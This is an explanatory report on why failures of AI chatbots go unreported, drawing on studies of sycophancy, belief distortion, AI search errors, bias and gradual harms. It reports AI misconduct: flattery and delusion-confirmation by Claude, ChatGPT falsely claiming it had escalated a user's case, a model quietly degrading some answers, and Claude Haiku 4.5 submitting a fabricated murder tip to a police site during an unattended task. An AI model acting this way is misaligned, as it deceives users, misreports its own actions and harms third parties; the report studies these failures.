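A transcript seldom shows what someone believes or does afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for harm. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as none, mild, moderate or severe. It is mild if Claude lets a minor error pass, such as a mistaken statistic, and moderate if Claude validates a questionable belief. It is severe if Claude confirms a delusion, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against the user, or supplies fabricated information.

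About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In one group of these conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were persecuting the user. The users kept asking whether they were crazy and took each answer as further confirmation. Allan Brooks had similarly asked ChatGPT for reality checks. In another group, Claude affirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Most often, Claude agreed with what the user already believed, and it less often invented claims outright.

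Rates differed widely by subject. Counting moderate and severe potential of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. It was below 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. A company that looked only at the overall rate would therefore see a reassuringly low number, in good part because so many conversations were about software.

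These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that measure doesn't count confusing moderate with severe as an error. An initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the estimate. False alarms inflate it, and even a few could do so considerably because the cases are so rare.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, in some cases a conspiracy theory that they then acted on. In 0.018%, a user had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. A common regret was that the message hadn't sounded like them.

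The researchers call these estimates a probable lower bound because people may never realise that a belief is false, and those who regret following Claude's advice have little reason to return and say so. This is a good reason to think the estimates undercount misled users, but a weaker reason to think they undercount the harm Claude caused, because some people would have believed the theory or sent an angry message without any help.

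At a larger company with 100 million conversations a day, the same rates of 0.076% and 0.048% would amount to 76,000 and 48,000 conversations a day. Ratings would not have exposed the problem either, since users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up than average.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates describe the user's condition, not the quality of the answer. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did for the first two rows.

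| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

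OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found are close only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of people who may be ill, regardless of how well ChatGPT answered them, while the other is the share of conversations in which Claude said something it shouldn't have, even if the user was healthy.

Signs of distress are also not evidence that ChatGPT harmed these users. Some would have been ill without it, and some may have got useful help from it. To estimate the number of failures, we would need to know how often ChatGPT answered them badly.

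OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable answers in real conversations by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health problems, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish how common those answers were before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 30% of answers to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%. It did publish absolute scores for tests built from difficult conversations. The updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time on suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, and 92% of the time on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, up from 27%. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use, because it chose the conversations for their difficulty.

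Deciding what counts as a bad answer is also a problem. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Letting AI judges look for trouble

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to find failures that nobody had thought to look for. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it. The search included only users whose settings allowed it. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

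Some of the failures were obvious to the user. One person asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that removed entire rows without a backup. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do. In other cases the user's tone only hinted at a problem, and in some the user seemed unable to notice the failure.

Sheahan doesn't report how common these failures were, so the study shows that they exist but doesn't add to the estimates of how many there are. Because the search starts from declines in users' mood, it could easily miss a conversation like Brooks's, in which the user becomes steadily more excited about a false discovery. It found one of the published examples, a possible romance scam, only because the user's pleas for money sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch.

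### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more recent figures. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from about 639,000 different users, and found nearly 38,000 in which the user wanted advice about what to do in their own life. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% for advice about relationships and 38% for advice about spirituality.

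Sycophancy appeared in nine per cent of the advice conversations, or about 3,400, which is one in 190 of the whole sample. That is roughly seven times the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs, but sycophancy includes much milder behaviour, such as agreeing that someone's partner is in the wrong after hearing only one side.

The study also suggests that a visible objection can be misleading. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. When a user disputes good advice until Claude gives in, the transcript is full of disagreement, but the failure is Claude's agreement at the end, which the user probably welcomes. A monitor that looks for complaints might flag the conversation for the wrong reason, or record it as a mistake that Claude corrected.

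Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models. In a test where models continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It also can't learn from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and it suggests interviewing people after they have received advice.

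### The cases the public knows about

The number of publicly known cases is tiny compared with these estimates. Reporters found nearly 50 mental health crises linked to ChatGPT, and the Human Line Project has gathered almost 300 accounts of delusional episodes. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week.

The first two numbers are counts of people whom a chatbot may have harmed, and the third is a count of people who may be ill, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. But the known cases could be a small part of the total even if ChatGPT rarely does damage. If it made matters worse for only one in 1,000 of those 560,000 people, that would be 560 people, more than the number of cases in either collection. Nobody has measured the proportion, and ChatGPT could have helped more of them than it harmed.

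The known cases often depend on a relative who is willing to speak. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, knew Sophie was anxious and sleeping badly, and attributed this to her job search. After a death like this, the user can't report anything, and the family may not know there is a conversation to look for.

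### Errors in AI search summaries

A chat transcript includes the user's next message, if there is one, but readers of search summaries usually don't reply to them. Outsiders can therefore measure how often the summaries are wrong, but not how often readers notice.

In the most widely reported test, run for The New York Times, the startup Oumi asked Google 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA set. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after a change to Gemini 3. The Decoder notes that the test did not show whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results.

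Google rejected the findings. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes the company's objections that the test used one AI to grade another, relied on a benchmark known to contain errors, and did not reflect what people search for. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact percentages. But errors in the benchmark would have affected both rounds in much the same way, so the improvement between them is easier to believe than either figure.

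In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) came closer to real searches by using queries trending on Google. They ran 55,393 of them in March and April 2026, got 7,583 overviews, and split the text into 98,020 claims. A language model compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and did not address 7.0%. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

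That works out at between one and two unsupported claims per overview. An unsupported claim may still be true but lack a suitable citation. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page it would loop around without entering orbit. Few readers would spot that error without opening the source, and Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

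Answers to medical questions can be checked more reliably, because doctors can specify in advance what a good answer must contain. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim. One such error is advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

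The 22.2% is not an error rate for all health searches, because the physicians may have named specific errors mainly where mistakes were likely. Even if none of the remaining overviews had contained such an error, the rate for the whole set would still have been 13%. The questions were written to test chatbots and were longer than typical searches, but the main results held for shorter questions. GPT-4.1, a language model, did the grading, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another.

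In the same study, 93.4% of the overviews passed a general check for factual errors, but 28% of those that passed contained an error the physicians had specifically anticipated. The grader found many more mistakes when it was given specific errors to check for. Ordinary readers have no such list, so they could easily miss these errors. Opening the cited pages might not help much, because Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's statements matched its sources and how accurate and complete it was.

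These results are compatible with Google's 2024 statement that fewer than one in seven million queries with an overview led to a content policy violation, because an overview can give the wrong interval between blood tests without violating any policy.

Errors may also be more common when the reader is already mistaken. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested AI overviews in Chinese search engines on yes-or-no questions. Excluding uncertain answers, the overviews were right more than 82% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but less than 60% when it was no. Someone who asks whether a false rumour is true therefore has a considerable chance of being told that it is, and has little reason to complain because the answer confirms what they had heard.

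## Why do users not report failures in their own conversations?

A 60-year-old man who had read about the health effects of table salt asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. Following its advice, he replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors treated him for days before he was lucid enough to tell them about the substitution and the chatbot. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2026) reports that the doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

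In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), the law and society scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described three steps from an injury to a dispute. The injured person recognises that something has harmed them (naming), holds someone else responsible (blaming), then tells that party and asks for a remedy (claiming). Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most drop out early. People don't notice the harm, put it down to bad luck, or complain to friends but not to whoever caused it.

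The man with bromide poisoning took the first step only because he became so ill. His doctors needed days to find out what to blame, and any claim he made would have lacked its main evidence. Someone who got slightly bad diet advice from a chatbot might never get past the first step.

In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni called something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. A programmer can test code from a chatbot, but much of the medical, legal and personal advice that people get from chatbots is hard to judge even after they use it, which helps explain why they have trouble recognizing failures.

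### Answers that users can't judge

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 short exchanges to 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. In each exchange, someone described a symptom and a chatbot replied. Five of the replies were wrong. About 77% of participants disagreed that the crudest of these was accurate; it told a person with worsening heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. But when the chatbot told someone with a headache and disturbed vision that it was probably eye strain or dehydration, only 42% disagreed, while 36% thought the advice was accurate and the rest were neutral.

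On average, people correctly rejected the advice in the five wrong replies 58% of the time, accepted it 23% of the time and were neutral 19% of the time. People who considered themselves good at understanding health information were not significantly more or less trusting than others.

The study was exploratory. The researchers decided which replies were wrong without asking a clinician, and all the participants saw the exchanges in the same order. The participants were also judging advice to an imaginary patient. But the survey asked them after every reply whether it was accurate, which doesn't happen in a real conversation, so they probably paid more attention to errors than ordinary users do.

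Patients find medical advice hard to judge, whoever gives it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians sorted answers from GPT-3, now a very old model, by accuracy. Lay people who didn't know the source called the low-accuracy AI answers valid 87% of the time and doctors' answers valid 81% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

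Even users with professional training often miss a model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical cases with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so trusting it was often sensible. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice only about 65% of the time. The rate was 92% when the advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one. A physician who gives up a right answer for a wrong one thinks the model has corrected a mistake, and so has no reason to report a failure.

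Users reject some of the incorrect advice that chatbots give them. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers on fairly clear-cut cases and found that they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct advice and 58.7% of its incorrect advice. When the chatbot presented itself as the health department's, they followed 90.5% of the correct advice and 9.1% of the incorrect advice. A chatbot's design can therefore make its users much better at noticing errors, though the same label may not work elsewhere.

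Regular users might also learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students, always wrong for others and right half the time for the rest. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

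When people saw the correct answers, they learned to rely on the better assistant. Across the experiments, they accepted advice from a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21%. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive in that case.

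Even feedback did not always stop people from relying on the assistant. In the first experiment, students who had just seen it get four questions wrong still accepted its answer to a fifth 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. They had been very unsure about that question, and people are most likely to consult a chatbot when they are unsure.

Jones and colleagues doubt that users often get such clear feedback outside the experiment. The results of financial or career advice may take years to arrive. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame, and many questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. The experiments may overstate how persuasive an ordinary mistake is, because the model was deliberately trying to convince people, but the finding about feedback matters more here. A user who never learns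 the right answer may keep trusting a chatbot that gives bad advice for a long time, and a developer who relies on that user to complain won't hear about the mistakes during that time.

### Failures that users like

Users may praise a chatbot for a failure they enjoy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

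The researchers then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four posts and read an AI answer that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards the participants rated themselves and the AI, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic AI.

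| Rating | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

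Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people judged sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs to be equally objective. The study had more than 2,400 participants when *Science* published it in March 2026. One reason for the result may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, a model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

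The second experiment compared the flattering adviser with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", rather than with a balanced one, so some of the preference for flattery may have been a dislike of being told off. Nobody knew who had been in the right in these conflicts, either. The first experiment is more convincing on that point, because the forum had at least agreed that the writer was at fault, and people still rated the answer that supported them higher.

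Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ratings that users gave Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions all received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings differed more when there were signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief still had above-average ratings. Those in which the user had acted against their own values were rated far below average, probably because many of these users had said they regretted it. So users can report this kind of failure with a thumbs-down, but only after they recognise it. The ratings also cover whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer.

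User approval can do more damage than silence because developers use it in training. Developers often train a preference model, which learns from people's judgements to predict which of two answers they would prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Suppose 70% of users approve of a flattering answer and 60% approve of a frank one. A chatbot trained only on these ratings would learn to flatter, even if a few of the flattered users later complained. OpenAI's April 2025 update went wrong in roughly this way, and the company's comparison test then favoured the updated model.

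A failure that users like, such as flattery, might also make them more forgiving of a chatbot's other faults. Complaints about those faults could then fall as the flattery increases, and the developer could mistake this for an improvement.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would encourage harmful answers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a "disempowering" reply, such as one that makes a moral judgement for the user instead of helping them decide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers used the preference model to pick the best reply from increasingly large groups. As the groups grew, disempowering replies should have become more common among the winners if the model scored them higher than other replies, and rarer if it scored them lower.

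The rate of these replies hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not reward them much, but it didn't discourage them either. The conversations were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, which could have hidden a small effect. Still, the result suggests that training directly on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did, is riskier than using a preference model with other aims built in, though such a model may still leave an existing failure in place.

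### Self-blame, shame and privacy

A user who recognises the harm may still not blame the chatbot. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and the summaries of these conversations mention crying and self-blame. One user wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition", while another told Claude "you made me do stupid things". Even the users who blamed Claude complained to Claude, not to Anthropic.

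It is often hard to tell how much of a failure is the user's fault. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some had help from GPT-4o or one of two other models, and the rest could use any source they liked. Alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group.

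These models are old now, but the results from newer ones also depend on what the user tells them and how the user interprets the answer. A person who leaves such a conversation with the wrong idea could reasonably conclude that they had asked the question badly. A developer who tested the model's medical knowledge would find very little wrong with it.

People sometimes follow advice that they already distrust, which gives them another reason to blame themselves. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) had people do computer security tasks with a chatbot's help. Most of those who used a deliberately bad version recognised that its advice to turn off the screen lock was wrong. But several participants who said they distrusted the chatbot did what it told them anyway. The good version also gave some participants questionable advice, which the researchers discovered only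 when they read the conversation logs. If people don't report bad advice to researchers who are studying them, they seem unlikely to report it to a company.

Users may not know what kind of fault they are dealing with. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who talked with a consistently wrong assistant knew afterwards that it was often wrong. But they thought it was about equally likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told by someone to mislead them, when in fact someone had told it to. Users who assume that a chatbot has made an honest mistake may see little to report.

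Nobody seems to have measured how many users don't report failures out of shame. Some might not, because reporting that a chatbot fed their delusion means admitting they believed it. Allan Brooks complained despite his fear that he was mentally ill, but others in his position may prefer to forget the experience.

The evidence on privacy is a little better. In a representative survey from early 2026 that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 36% of American adults who used AI for health advice said that a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. To report a failure, these people would have to give up some of that privacy, because a useful report usually includes the conversation. The usual rules on medical privacy also don't cover the company that would receive it. The conversations that people most want to keep private, such as those about illness, sex, suicide or a failing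 marriage, are often the ones in which bad advice can do serious harm.

### Reports that lead nowhere

DeVerna and colleagues write that users have no channel for reporting harm from AI health advice. Users can press a thumbs-down button or write to the company, but those reports stay with the company that caused the problem, whereas reports about drugs go into a public record where people can find patterns. Brooks's case shows how badly a company's own channel can work.

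When Brooks asked whether ChatGPT had really escalated his conversation, it replied that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert and that it had also raised one itself. When he asked about the report a few hours later, it told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that his case was awaiting human review as "a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had not escalated anything, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

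Brooks was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI directly. Adler mentions that another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

The support team's generic replies did not address what he had written. He said he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", and the first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. When he asked for the safety or legal team, the second reply explained that chatbots can hallucinate and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

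The advice about the thumbs-down was poorly suited to Brooks's complaint, because a rating of one answer could not have conveyed something that had built up over three weeks. Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and often aren't equipped to help someone in crisis.

A user can also complain to a regulator, but few do. In October 2025, Wired reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had received 200 consumer complaints mentioning ChatGPT between November 2022 and August 2025. Several described delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. In one, from March 2025, a mother in Salt Lake City complained on her son's behalf that ChatGPT was telling him not to take his prescribed medication.

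By the summer of 2025 ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so 200 complaints in almost three years is very few. The reporting rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of those users had something to complain about. Many of them live outside the United States, and Americans may not think of complaining to a trade regulator when a chatbot gives them bad advice.

A survey could in principle do better by asking people whether a chatbot had harmed them and whom they told, but there seems to be no good survey of this kind. It would miss injuries that people hadn't noticed, a problem Felstiner, Abel and Sarat recognised in their own field. The answers would therefore give the share of recognised failures that people report, which would be higher than the share of all failures that they report.

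### Users who do complain

Some users complain quickly and in detail, as programmers using Claude Code did in March 2026. This suggests that many people will complain if they can recognise a failure and reporting it takes little effort.

People who notice errors may also become less willing to use a chatbot. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated their willingness to use a chatbot again at 3.58 on average if it had given correct answers and 1.76 if it had given incorrect ones. Their willingness to recommend it fell from 3.32 to 1.60. This is a much bigger difference than the one Cheng and colleagues found between flattering and critical advice. But someone who just stops using a chatbot has not reported the error, so the developer can see that a customer has left but has to guess why.

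Other users recognise a harm later, as Brooks did. Sharma and colleagues could count regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who felt it only after the conversation ended.

Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the high ratings reflect "a robust human desire to defer" rather than a mistake. People follow the advice of doctors and lawyers without working everything out for themselves, and someone might knowingly want a chatbot to write a difficult message or settle a minor moral question. If that person would still be glad of it a year later, the thumbs-up was correct and there was no failure to report.

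This explanation is reasonable for some of the ratings, especially where users hand over tasks or decisions. It is much less convincing where users have come to believe something false, because very few people would knowingly ask for that. Cheng and colleagues' participants do not seem to have made an informed choice either, since they thought the flattering AI was as objective as the critical one. An experiment could test the explanation by telling people which answers had flattered them and then asking them to rate the answers again. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

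## Which failures leave no user able to notice them?

Someone who finds out that a chatbot flattered them can reread the conversation and see where it happened, but a job applicant whom a model marked down because of his name has only a rejection letter that looks like everyone else's. Failures like this are structurally quiet, meaning that they go unreported because of how they work. More users, or more conscientious ones, would not get them reported. Evidence of them often exists, but it may be in other people's cases or in logs that nobody reads.

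### Unequal treatment

An applicant can't know that a decision was unfair without seeing what a different person with the same qualifications would have got. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated that comparison in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with each applicant's apparent gender and race assigned at random. This made the groups equally qualified on average, so a consistent difference in scores had to come from the models. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men scored lower than comparable applicants. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences could change an applicant's chances by about one to three percentage points.

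Suppose such a bias lowers a Black man's chance of passing the first screening from 50% to 47%. Of every 100 who apply, 53 fail instead of 50, and nobody can tell which three would otherwise have passed. Someone would have to compare about 5,000 Black men with 5,000 equally qualified white men to be confident, at three standard deviations, that the gap isn't due to chance. A large employer could do this if it kept the scores and knew the applicants' race. An applicant could submit the same résumé twice under different names, but one pair of results would prove little, since a model can score the same résumé differently from one run to the next.

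The study tested models that are now old, and it measured how they scored résumés, not whom employers hired. A recruiter who reads the applications afterwards could correct the bias or add to it. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. A company that tested only for discrimination against women would have found none and missed the lower scores for Black men.

Developers sometimes give certain users worse answers on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 weakened some answers to requests about developing frontier AI models without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A weakened answer would have looked like an ordinary, slightly disappointing reply. People knew about the practice because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. After criticism, the company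 agreed to make the restriction visible by openly sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a later report by Fortune (2026). Unlike waiting for complaints, disclosure allowed critics to object to the policy without proving that it had affected them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an algorithm treated people unequally for years, although many of those affected knew something was badly wrong. Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk of error or fraud, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model did not show them the reasons for those scores. The authority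 could make parents repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if it accused them of fraud or if they had made small mistakes.

These parents noticed the harm and knew that the tax authority was demanding the money, but they could not see that nationality affected the model's scores, because each family had only its own letters. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. When parents obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out much of the text. In July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

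The model was only part of the problem. The authority's strict reading of the law turned minor errors into huge debts, and a team of officials, not the algorithm, had targeted the 232 families because of the childminding agency they used. Much of the delay came from how officials handled complaints. But parents' complaints were poorly suited to revealing the unequal scoring. The tax authority had the scores and nationalities in its records, and an analyst could probably have compared them within days.

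### Changes that take months

Dependence on a chatbot, the loss of a skill and a drift in someone's opinions all happen gradually. A person who sees friends a little less each month may never connect this with the chatbot, and no single conversation in the log would look like a failure.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the trial that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025, tried to measure this sort of change. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Participants talked about whatever they liked, answered a daily personal question, such as what they were most grateful for, or discussed an impersonal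 topic, such as how historical events had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that does harm.

At the end of a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence.

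But the researchers did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not remove that effect. Participants' average loneliness fell slightly over the month, as did their contact with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

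Random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's design. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice saw less of other people than heavy users of text. But comparing people with equal usage undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the voices also made people talk for longer. Users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and text users 4.35, so someone who typed for six minutes a day was an unusually keen text user.

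A trial could test heavy use directly by randomly limiting some participants' time and giving others no chatbot, but it would also need to last longer. Participants in this study averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while Allan Brooks spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT during his three weeks. The study was also too small to reveal much about rare crises. If 0.07% of participants had shown signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI later estimated among its weekly users, that would have been fewer than one person.

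Loss of skill is sometimes easier to detect, because other people keep records of the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

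Different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall, since nobody assigned the doctors at random. But no doctor would have noticed a change like this in their own work, because when a doctor misses a growth, the bowel looks healthy to them and the patient goes home reassured.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

That patient never used the AI and may not know that the doctor did. People in this position can't report a failure, and the person who used the system may be satisfied with it.

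In January 2020 police in the Detroit area arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry picture from the shop's security camera. Kashmir Hill describes in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) how Williams held the picture next to his face to show that it was someone else, and learned from the detectives' reaction that a computer had picked him out. He knew he was innocent, but until then he had no way of knowing that software was involved. The police were the software's users, and it had given them the suspect they wanted.

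If the detectives hadn't mentioned face recognition, Williams might have blamed a mistaken witness. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone and to review earlier cases in which they had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. Such a review can find people who never learned why the police suspected them, but only if the police recorded their use of the software.

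Chatbots can cause similar harm on a smaller scale. When a chatbot assures someone that they were right in a quarrel and they become less willing to make up, the other person is harmed too but never sees the conversation. If a colleague uses Grok in a private chat to alter a woman's photograph, she may not learn that the picture exists. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok could detect this failure because they were both the users and the people in the photographs, which is rarely true outside such tests.

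Reading more conversations would reveal some of this harm, such as the altered photograph, which is in the log. But a transcript of relationship advice contains only one side of the quarrel. To find out whether the advice was fair, a reviewer would have to ask the other person, and developers have good privacy reasons not to do that.

### Agents that act unobserved

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms. When an agent works unattended, there may be no user in the conversation.

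At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. An automated process had given the model randomly selected web pages and asked it to invent and perform example tasks on them. One page described a murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

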